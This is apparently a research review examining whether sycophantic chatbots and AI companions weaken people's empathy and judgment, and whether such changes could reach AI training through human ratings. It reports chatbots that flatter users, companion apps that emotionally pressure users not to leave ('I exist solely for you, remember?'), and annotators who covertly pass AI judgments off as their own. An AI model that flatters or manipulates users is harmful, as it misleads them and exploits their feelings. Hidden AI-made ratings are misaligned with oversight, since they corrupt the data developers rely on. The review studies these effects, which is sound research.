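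A chatbot instructed to flatter users more had a weaker moderating effect, but it didn't push people significantly further apart than using no chatbot. This is probably because even one-sided advice contains some arguments the user hadn't considered, and because people take the slant into account. People who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than others, which is some evidence against the idea that heavy users become easier to flatter.

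None of the 30 decisions involved a personal conflict, such as a quarrel with a sister. The sharing game raises a moral question, but players don't have to admit that they hurt someone. The experiment therefore shows that sycophantic advice doesn't always distort decisions, but not that it is harmless in personal conflicts.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Its neutral chatbot used a second AI step to remove approving language from replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. So flattery may make people surer of themselves without making them harsher toward others. The result also suggests that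 part of the gap in Cheng's experiments came from the disapproving replies.

### Repeated conversations and warnings

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial, in which 1,364 Americans either had no assigned chatbot or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. Many of the topics were about questionable decisions where flattery might do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

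The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong) compared with the neutral one. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice.

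This is the best evidence here on whether flattery changes judgment over time, and it gives step 3 little support. It isn't decisive, since questionnaires about humility don't test whether someone can judge a quarrel fairly. The trial better supports a change in how people value human company. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt less need to keep discussing the problem. If they act on that feeling, their friends will have fewer chances to comfort them, as step 2 supposes.

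Warning people about chatbots' flattery may not protect them, because noticing it may not be enough. The psychologist Anat Perry wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue as Cheng's experiments. She told Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that people notice the flattery more as they use these systems, and that it feels good.

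In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner made people trust the chatbot a little less, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small benefit, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how right people felt.

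For step 5, this means that telling raters about their bias may not correct it. If a developer warned raters about flattery, the raters might describe the assistant as less trustworthy but still judge the conflict as before.

### A small bias passed from people to AI and back

The experiments so far start with a biased AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, also studied how people's judgments make an AI biased. Their main experiment had three stages:

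1. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.
2. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgments. On new sets, it chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time.
3. Fifty other people judged sets of faces, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Before they met the network, they chose "more sad" 50 percent of the time. By the last of six rounds, they did so 61 percent of the time.

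The last figure counts answers people gave before seeing the network's judgment of that set, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers. When other people replaced the network in the same three stages, the bias did not grow.

Both the network's answers and people's belief that the answers came from AI contributed. People who believed the network was another person reached 55 percent in the last round. Those who saw human answers but believed they came from AI also reached about 55 percent. People changed their answer 33 percent of the time when the network disagreed with them, compared with 11 percent when they knew a human disagreed.

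The network exaggerated the bias because the judgments it learned from were so inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot retrained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias toward "sad", and its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set of faces as sad. Nothing in the faces predicted those labels, so it made the fewest errors by always giving the more common one.

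Random error in ratings may therefore make a system rely more heavily on a bias that people already share. People's judgments of whether a reply is caring are probably inconsistent too, so a slight shared preference for flattery could matter more in those judgments than in judgments of fact. But the network could only give one of two answers, and a reward model that estimates how strongly people prefer a reply might exaggerate the bias less.

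People had been correcting their bias on their own as they practiced, but the AI brought it back. In the first stage, they chose "more sad" 57 percent of the time in the first round and 52 percent after that.

In another experiment, people saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed White men. Asked afterward which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked the White man 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

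Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these effects lasted. They also stopped after one cycle and did not train a second network on judgments from the people whom the first had biased. Their description of small errors snowballing is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from that one cycle. Judging whether a crowd of faces looks sad is also much simpler than judging who wronged whom.

An earlier study, *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, found that slanted AI estimates of people's emotions shifted viewers' impressions of those people. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which participants matched a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly.

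Bias doesn't always spread in this way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters. The patterns of errors were very similar before ChatGPT was released (a correlation of .87) but not afterward (−.28). If forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, the patterns should have become more similar. The fall is hard to interpret, though, because the questions may have changed between the two periods. The earlier similarity suggests the models had learned people's existing biases.

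### Advice that takes the other side

If biased AI can make people's judgment worse, better AI might improve it. Glickman and Sharot found such an improvement in a task where people estimated what share of dots were moving to the right. After people worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Family quarrels have no such correct answer, so the nearest equivalent to an accurate algorithm is advice that makes the user consider the absent person's side.

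The disapproving chatbot in Cheng's live chat did roughly that, and its users were more willing to make amends than those who got flattery. The experiment had no group that went without advice, so it can't show whether the disapproving chatbot made people fairer than they would have been alone. In the three-week trial, people with the challenging chatbot felt less certain of their views than those with the sycophantic one. Becoming less certain doesn't always make someone's judgment fairer, since a person whose partner mistreats her may need to become more certain.

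Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults talk to one of three versions of a chatbot. One argued firmly against the participant's view on a divisive political topic such as gun regulation, another argued against it while asking questions and showing more acceptance, and the third discussed something unrelated as a control. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views. This result may not extend to personal conflicts, because people can moderate a political opinion without having to admit that they treated someone badly.

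*AI's Rational Empathy Promotes Reconciliation in Conflict* tested AI role-play on personal conflicts in two experiments. The role-play improved outcomes in some situations but not generally. In the second experiment, AI did more than a human counselor to make people intend to talk to the other person. Its replies focused on solving the problem, while the counselor's focused more on feelings and the relationship. The results are promising for particular conflicts, but don't show that people became fairer judges of other conflicts.

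People may also avoid advice that challenges them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average, and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They still exchanged about as many messages with the objective assistant as with the sycophantic one.

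Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which seems to contradict this. But the ordinary one already flattered people. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with 102 other models and found it about as sycophantic as average, with no trend toward more flattery over time. Users may like roughly the amount of flattery they get now and dislike much more or much less.

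Assistants might avoid some of this resistance by accepting a user's feelings without endorsing what she did. In an experiment by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih with more than 1,200 people, reported in UCLA Anderson Review, a chatbot that expressed empathy left people less angry about workplace tension than one that ignored their emotions. An assistant could tell Ruth that the phone call sounds upsetting, then ask how her sister might have felt. Ruth might be more willing to consider that question if she were less angry, though the experiment, as reported, measured anger and not fairness.

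Some users already want such restraint. A young adult in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) asked that AI not make the other person "feel like a villain" and added, "let me decide that". Couples in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) used a chatbot together and described it as an impartial third perspective that encouraged them to acknowledge each other's feelings instead of arguing about who was right. Using it together gives the assistant both sides, but Ruth could do this only if her sister agreed to join.

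## Surveys and long-term studies of AI companion users

Most of the experiments on flattering advice measured people after a single conversation, but some people talk to a chatbot most evenings for months. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company or emotional support over time, whether it is an app built for that purpose, such as Replika or Character.AI, or a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

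### How many people use AI for company

In 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 15,925.

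Around 93 percent of these young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one used an AI companion, about four in five companion users would still have had a friend they could have talked to. Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

Surveys of other groups give different figures. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, had a companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet interact socially with systems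 such as ChatGPT. In YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia shows people are using chatbots*, 15 percent of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. These surveys asked different questions of different populations, so their figures can't show a trend.

Companionship also makes up a small part of people's use of general assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages. This is compatible with the surveys if many people confide in an assistant occasionally but use it mostly for other things.

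For step 1, the surveys show that AI support is common, but not how much human support it replaces. Gallup's researchers say their results don't show whether AI companionship supplements or replaces human relationships. In the Elon survey, 59 percent of companion users said they would rather talk with friends or family. Some of them may turn to AI when nobody else is awake, in which case it replaces very little human support.

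National trends are also weak evidence of how chatbots affect loneliness. YouGov found that the share of Australians who felt lonely fell from 39 to 29 percent between September 2025 and May 2026, while people were using chatbots in more personal ways, but this doesn't show that chatbots caused the decline.

### Why companion users are lonelier

The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. One explanation, the displacement hypothesis, is that time spent with an AI companion replaces time with people.

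The causation could also run in reverse, since lonely people have more reason to look for an AI companion. This would produce the same survey result even if companions did no harm. Something else could also cause both loneliness and companion use. The death of a spouse, for example, could make someone lonelier and lead them to start talking to a chatbot.

The secure-base hypothesis predicts that AI companions bring their users closer to other people. It comes from attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their carers. A child who trusts that a parent will be there is more willing to explore, and an anxious adult with a reliable AI companion might likewise be more willing to phone a friend.

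A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers can learn more by following the same people over time to see which change came first, and more still by randomly assigning what each person uses, so that lonely people are equally likely to end up in every group.

### A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Most participants had never used a companion app.

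The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. Each person typed to the ordinary chatbot or spoke to one with either a businesslike or a more expressive voice. They either chose their own topics or received a daily prompt, which was personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as history and technology).

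These differences had very small effects. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended an estimated 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people who typed. Those who had personal conversations ended an estimated 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their topics, but they were also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

Even these comparisons do not rest on random assignment alone, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people chatted each day. The type of chatbot affected that time, which was 4.4 minutes for typing and 6.2 minutes for the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can distort a randomized comparison.

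The result most often used to support displacement is about heavy use. After adjustment for their starting levels, people who chatted for longer each day finished the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03), socialized less with other people (−0.05), and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10). But participants chose how long to chat, so reverse causation is possible here too. The adjustment accounts for differences in loneliness on the first day, but not for later changes, such as when someone quarrels with her husband in the second week and then talks to ChatGPT for an hour every night.

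Across all nine conditions, people became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both trends. The average participant used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum and far less than a devoted Character.AI user spends.

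### Two weeks without AI

Zhao's team provided much of the missing comparison by asking people who already used AI to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for new ChatGPT messages. People in the two-week group received $80 if they complied.

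| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
| Time spent socializing, from daily reports | +0.13 | No, but the gap widened over the two weeks |
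| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | Yes |

A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. Giving up AI had no detectable effect on people's mood or broader well-being. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier studies by Ibrahim's team and by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed AI users over similar periods and also found limited evidence of changes in well-being.

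These results are a better test of displacement than the trial's figures on heavy use, but participants knew what they had given up. Some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to see more people, and then done so or said they had. About 14 percent of the two-week group didn't complete the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the one-day group, although the estimates changed little when the researchers corrected for the difference. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81 percent had fully complied.

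Few of the participants were using AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent, and only 3.2 percent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7 percent of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. Some asked relatives for recipes, for example, or tried out ideas on colleagues.

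If Ruth calls her sister for a soup recipe, she might hear in her sister's voice that something is wrong and comfort her. If she asks an assistant instead, she loses that chance, even though asking for a recipe isn't delegating emotional labor. This complicates research on step 2. People who have AI write their condolences probably also use it for recipes and spreadsheets, so if they drift away from their friends, the ghostwriting may not be the reason.

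### Following users for a year

A two-week study is too short to show how a friendship fades. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for 12 months. The participants answered four surveys in that time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

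Repeated surveys can show whether increased chatbot use comes before increased loneliness, which fits displacement, or after it, which fits reverse causation. Folk and Dunn found some evidence of each, depending on how they measured loneliness. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness when they used a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

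The abstract gives no effect sizes or dropout figures, and it includes a caution that the analyses were exploratory. The two measures also disagree, which is another reason for caution. A single question picks up passing moods more easily, so companions might affect how isolated people feel without affecting how many people they can rely on. The result could also be a measurement artifact.

Checking which change came first doesn't rule out a third factor that caused both. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers tracked major events such as breakups and moves to make sure these didn't explain the results. This helps rule out sudden changes but is less useful for gradual ones, such as a slowly deepening depression that makes someone turn to a chatbot first and feel isolated later.

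Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School criticizes both the MIT and OpenAI trial and this panel for lacking a control group without AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) calls them important early efforts and notes that their authors discuss such limits. The criticism applies most directly to the trial, where a group without a chatbot would have shown whether participants would have socialized less that month anyway. Folk and Dunn were observing people's ordinary habits, so adding a true control group would have required an experiment.

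### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI and got answers from 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the 63 percent who dropped out had stopped using the recruitment website. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections can't remove every difference.

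The survey measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. Six questions measured well-being: satisfaction with life, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging. Another measured how much time people spent with others in person.

Users who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so a year later, and people with high engagement at the second survey had lower well-being, even after adjustment for their earlier well-being. Less time with other people accounted for part of this link. Each standard deviation of more intense use went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. The part of the link that runs through in-person time is therefore roughly 0.02 standard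 deviations (0.17 × 0.14).

That is very small, and the direction is uncertain. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so on this point the year-long study provides only a snapshot. Someone whose best friend moved away between the surveys would have less company, talk to Character.AI more and feel worse, without the chatbot having displaced anyone. Adjusting for earlier well-being doesn't rule this out. To check whether timing mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated what people's use might have been between the surveys. The link between use and lower well-being persisted but weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use.

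The same group had previously studied Character.AI users at one point in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few human contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. That design can't support the headline's suggestion that companions may worsen loneliness, because isolated and unhappy people have the most reason to seek such support.

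*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research from the journal *Psychology & Marketing* on companions that mimic emotional intelligence. These companions can improve users' mental health while possibly harming their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared through augmented reality, which places digital images in the user's surroundings. The harm is described more cautiously in the article than in its headline, so this is weaker evidence of displacement than Zhao's experiment. If the pattern is right, a user could sincerely report feeling better while seeing less of her friends.

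### Evidence that companions help

The most direct contrary evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas and three colleagues. In one experiment, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than activities such as watching YouTube. In a later review, De Freitas adds that the benefit continued through a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next.

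Temporary relief is compatible with Folk and Dunn's results. A midnight conversation may make Ruth feel better that night, even if a year of them may leave her with fewer people to call. A person can also feel cared for and remain lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analyzed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Those with deeper AI relationships felt much more closeness and belonging, but relationship depth was only weakly related to loneliness.

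In another, longer study that De Freitas reviews, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have put the chatbot at a disadvantage, though being able to meet is one of the advantages human friends have over chatbots.

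A six-week study of college students gives the secure-base hypothesis some support. Students with a wellness companion became less lonely, reported better well-being and felt more connected to their university compared with students who had no app, a comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. However, a companion designed to promote wellness may encourage students to join in with campus life, while a developer trying to maximize the time students spend with a companion has no reason to make it do so. Students can also feel connected to a university without having anyone there to confide in. De Freitas considers the secure base the least certain of the parallels between AI companions and human attachments.

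Some users also rehearse with their companions. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* mentions adults who role-play situations they might face in romantic or other settings. This is closer to coaching than delegation. Whether it builds skill probably depends on how the companion responds. In Kumar's experiment, people who practiced with a simulated partner but got no feedback hardly improved, and novice counselors in Louie's study grew more confident as their empathy fell. A companion that praises every attempt could have the same effect.

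### Loneliness and empathy are different things

The claim about alignment depends more on whether companion users can still understand and judge other people than on whether they are lonely. Someone who sees nobody all week may still listen better than someone with twenty friends. Time spent with people is a closer measure of how much someone practices these skills, but still a rough one. Zhao's daily surveys recorded how many people participants dealt with and for how long, so an hour watching football with a friend counts the same as an hour comforting him.

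None of these studies reports a test of whether people can comfort someone or judge a quarrel fairly. Fang's team did measure empathy, but toward the chatbot, and people who shared what they took to be its feelings finished slightly less lonely. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked how attached 110 companion users became to a new chatbot they talked to once a week for four weeks. The closest test of judgment over time is still Ibrahim's three-week trial, in which a flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong.

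These studies provide some evidence for step 2, because AI use seems to reduce people's opportunities to care for one another, but almost none for step 3.

These studies also surveyed only the users, not the friends and relatives who miss out on practice in comforting them. Zhang's team recognize that time spent with AI companions takes away other people's opportunities to give support, and suggest that these losses could add up across a community.

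Apart from displacement, companions may affect how people care for others by prompting users to care for them. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms. When users tried to leave, all five used tactics that played on their emotions, such as the chatbot message "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who stays to console the chatbot is doing emotional labor for a machine. De Freitas predicts that people who feel responsible for a companion will invest less care in other people, even if they don't rely on it for comfort. Nobody has yet tested this. Looking after a companion could conceivably keep a lonely person in the habit of caring instead, though it would give them little practice in finding the right words if the chatbot responds well to any kind word.

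### Adolescents

The argument from practice is strongest for teenagers, but the evidence on them is the weakest and consists almost entirely of surveys. De Freitas summarizes a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media. Seventy-two percent had tried an AI companion, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month and 13 percent used one daily. Twelve percent used companions for emotional or mental health support, and 18 percent practiced social interactions with them.

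When they had a serious matter to discuss, a third of the teenagers had at some point gone to an AI companion instead of a human. This is closer to evidence of displacement than most survey results, because these teenagers reported choosing one over the other. They lost some practice at asking for help, and if the person passed over was a classmate rather than a parent or counselor, another young person lost some practice at giving it.

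Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports on a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of whom had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. When asked where it was easy to discuss mental health and personal issues, 68 percent named friends, 61 percent parents, 51 percent chatbots and 37 percent psychologists. Chatbots may therefore be replacing professionals more than friends, in which case young people would lose less practice with one another. But people don't always turn to whoever is easiest to talk to, and the survey combines schoolchildren with working adults.

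Gallup's results also point to causes that have little to do with AI. Young people who had no friends, online or in person, were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. This remained true after controlling for country, age, gender and how well they got on with their parents. Lonely teenagers who use AI companions may therefore have had few people to talk to long before they started using them.

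The year-long studies by Folk and Dunn and by Zhang's team followed only adults, and the average age in the MIT and OpenAI trial was about 40. Researchers can't assume that the effects on those adults would be stronger in teenagers. In the trial, older participants tended to finish slightly more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Teenagers might be more vulnerable because they are still learning how to comfort a friend, or less vulnerable because school puts them among other people every day.

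## Studies of the human ratings used to train AI systems

A change in companion users would reach AI systems only if those users, or people who had changed in the same way, supplied the ratings that developers train on (step 4), and developers missed the change or left it uncorrected (step 5).

### Who supplies the ratings

Developers collect ratings from paid annotators, hired experts and their own users. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' methods, reports that Anthropic hired Americans to annotate a 2022 dataset through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and later through the freelancing site Upwork. About 80 percent of the annotators were 45 or younger, and more than 70 percent had an undergraduate or master's education. For later models, Anthropic has relied on outside platforms that find and manage the workers.

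Some annotators give their own opinions instead of applying a developer's rules about what to prefer. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) contains the opinions of 3,603 such annotators in five countries. If any of them had come to like flattery, no rule would have kept that preference out of their ratings.

According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people hired for expert work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), which draws on leaked documents, reports that hired workers read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. A stranger may therefore read what a user tells ChatGPT about someone else.

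No published survey seems to have asked annotators whether they delegate emotional labor. Many probably do, since they resemble Zhu and Molnar's participants, who were also fairly young and did paid tasks online. Nearly half of those participants had recently used AI to write messages. User ratings can come from anyone who delegates to the AI, since a person who has ChatGPT write a condolence letter can also give the letter a thumbs-up.

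Labeling might also change the annotators. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists how repeated labeling shifts a person's preferences as an open question.

How much it matters if raters' judgment erodes depends on what their ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. If raters only extend the developer's own judgment, the developer can overrule them when their judgment drifts. If their ratings are evidence about which replies are good, eroded judgment makes that evidence less accurate. But if raters have the authority to decide how an assistant should behave, it is hard to see who could call their changed preferences a mistake.

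### Raters who hand the work to AI

Some annotators use AI to do their work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers paid to summarize texts had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program that detects AI writing. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at around 30 percent for a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

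Those estimates date from ChatGPT's first year. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed them. Nine of the 155 researchers used AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a popular recruitment site, admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

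All these figures concern written answers. Choosing the better of two replies takes one click, so a rater saves less effort by asking a chatbot. But chatbot use is also harder to detect from clicks, because researchers relied most on writing style and unusually fast work, and a click has no writing style. The problem also occurs in commercial training. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. The dismissals don't show how many others went unnoticed.

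When a rater asks a chatbot which reply is kinder, the developer receives the chatbot's judgment labeled as a human's. The developer can't choose the principles behind that judgment, as it could if it used AI feedback openly. Collecting ratings from many people normally helps because their individual errors cancel out, but they won't if the raters all consult the same model. *Prevalence and prevention* found that AI-assisted answers were good but resembled one another.

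An AI's suggestions can influence raters even when the raters make the final choice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labeled texts on subjective questions, and some of them saw an AI's suggestions. Those who did worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which shifted the overall pattern of labels toward the AI's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the AI, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who tested an assistant this way would mistake its influence on the raters for accuracy.

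### How much moral choices change without AI

Researchers need to know how much people's judgments normally vary before they can attribute a change in ratings to delegation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants had up to five sessions within two weeks. They judged 60 pairs in each session, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

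Those 404 people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the case. They changed it more often when each patient had several points in their favor. People who took more factors into account were also less consistent, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistency.

The result is a baseline for studies of delegation, not evidence of erosion, because nobody in the experiment delegated caring or judging to an AI. Suppose a developer asks raters to judge the same 1,000 pairs of replies again after a month, and 150 answers change. That many changes would be unremarkable. If the changes were only noise, about 75 answers would switch from the candid reply to the flattering one and about 75 the other way. If 100 switched toward flattery and 50 away from it, support for candor would have fallen by five percentage points, which looks more like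 a preference shift. To link that shift to delegation, the developer would still need to compare raters who delegate with similar raters who don't.

Keswani and colleagues tried to separate moral change from noise by measuring stability in two ways. One was how often a person gave the same answer to a repeated case. For the other, they fitted a simple model to each session's choices and checked whether the models from different sessions made the same predictions. Dividing people at the midpoint of each measure gave four groups:

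| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Agree | 147 | Relied more on the factors they cared about most |
| Stable | Disagree | 49 | Also narrowed their focus, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Agree | 55 | Kept weighing many factors in much the same way |
| Unstable | Disagree | 153 | Kept changing how much each factor counted |

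The third group's choices look most like noise around a steady view. People in the first two groups might have worked out what matters or become tired and taken a shortcut, and their choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed, and that researchers need to ask people why. The same would hold for a rater who had started to prefer soothing replies.

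Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on each person's choices, it was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the fourth group than for the first. In three of four comparisons, the fourth group's models also got worse as more time passed after training. A system trained on such a person's ratings would need new ones fairly often, so any harmful change in the ratings would also reach the system sooner.

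Feedback collected for training AI systems has problems similar to those found in two weeks of choices about strangers' kidneys, though those choices may be a poor guide to how people judge comfort over several years. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. In two datasets of human feedback, the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ratings can therefore change a good deal just because a developer changes which raters to include, and someone looking for eroded judgment could easily mistake that change for erosion.

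### What Claude users approve of

User ratings come from the people most likely to have delegated emotional labor. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model graded the rest on three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, leave moral judgments to the AI, or leave personal decisions and actions to it. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations. More than 95 percent of the model's grades were within one level of human graders' on a four-level scale, but this is a loose standard, since "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart.

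A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer still, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

When users left actions to Claude, the most common pattern was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote messages that people appeared to use unchanged, most often in personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. This goes further than Ruth's single letter because these users delegated their messages throughout a courtship.

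According to the summary of that group, users returned for instructions "without developing independent communication capacity." A language model wrote that line, and it's impossible to tell from single conversations whether anyone's ability changed. Sharma and colleagues say they studied what happens to people in a given situation, not whether people lose capacities. The study is therefore evidence for step 1, since it found thorough ghostwriting in real use, but not for steps 2 or 3.

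In around 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often came back upset about what they had sent, with remarks such as "it wasn't me." Altogether, 0.018 percent of conversations contained signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way.

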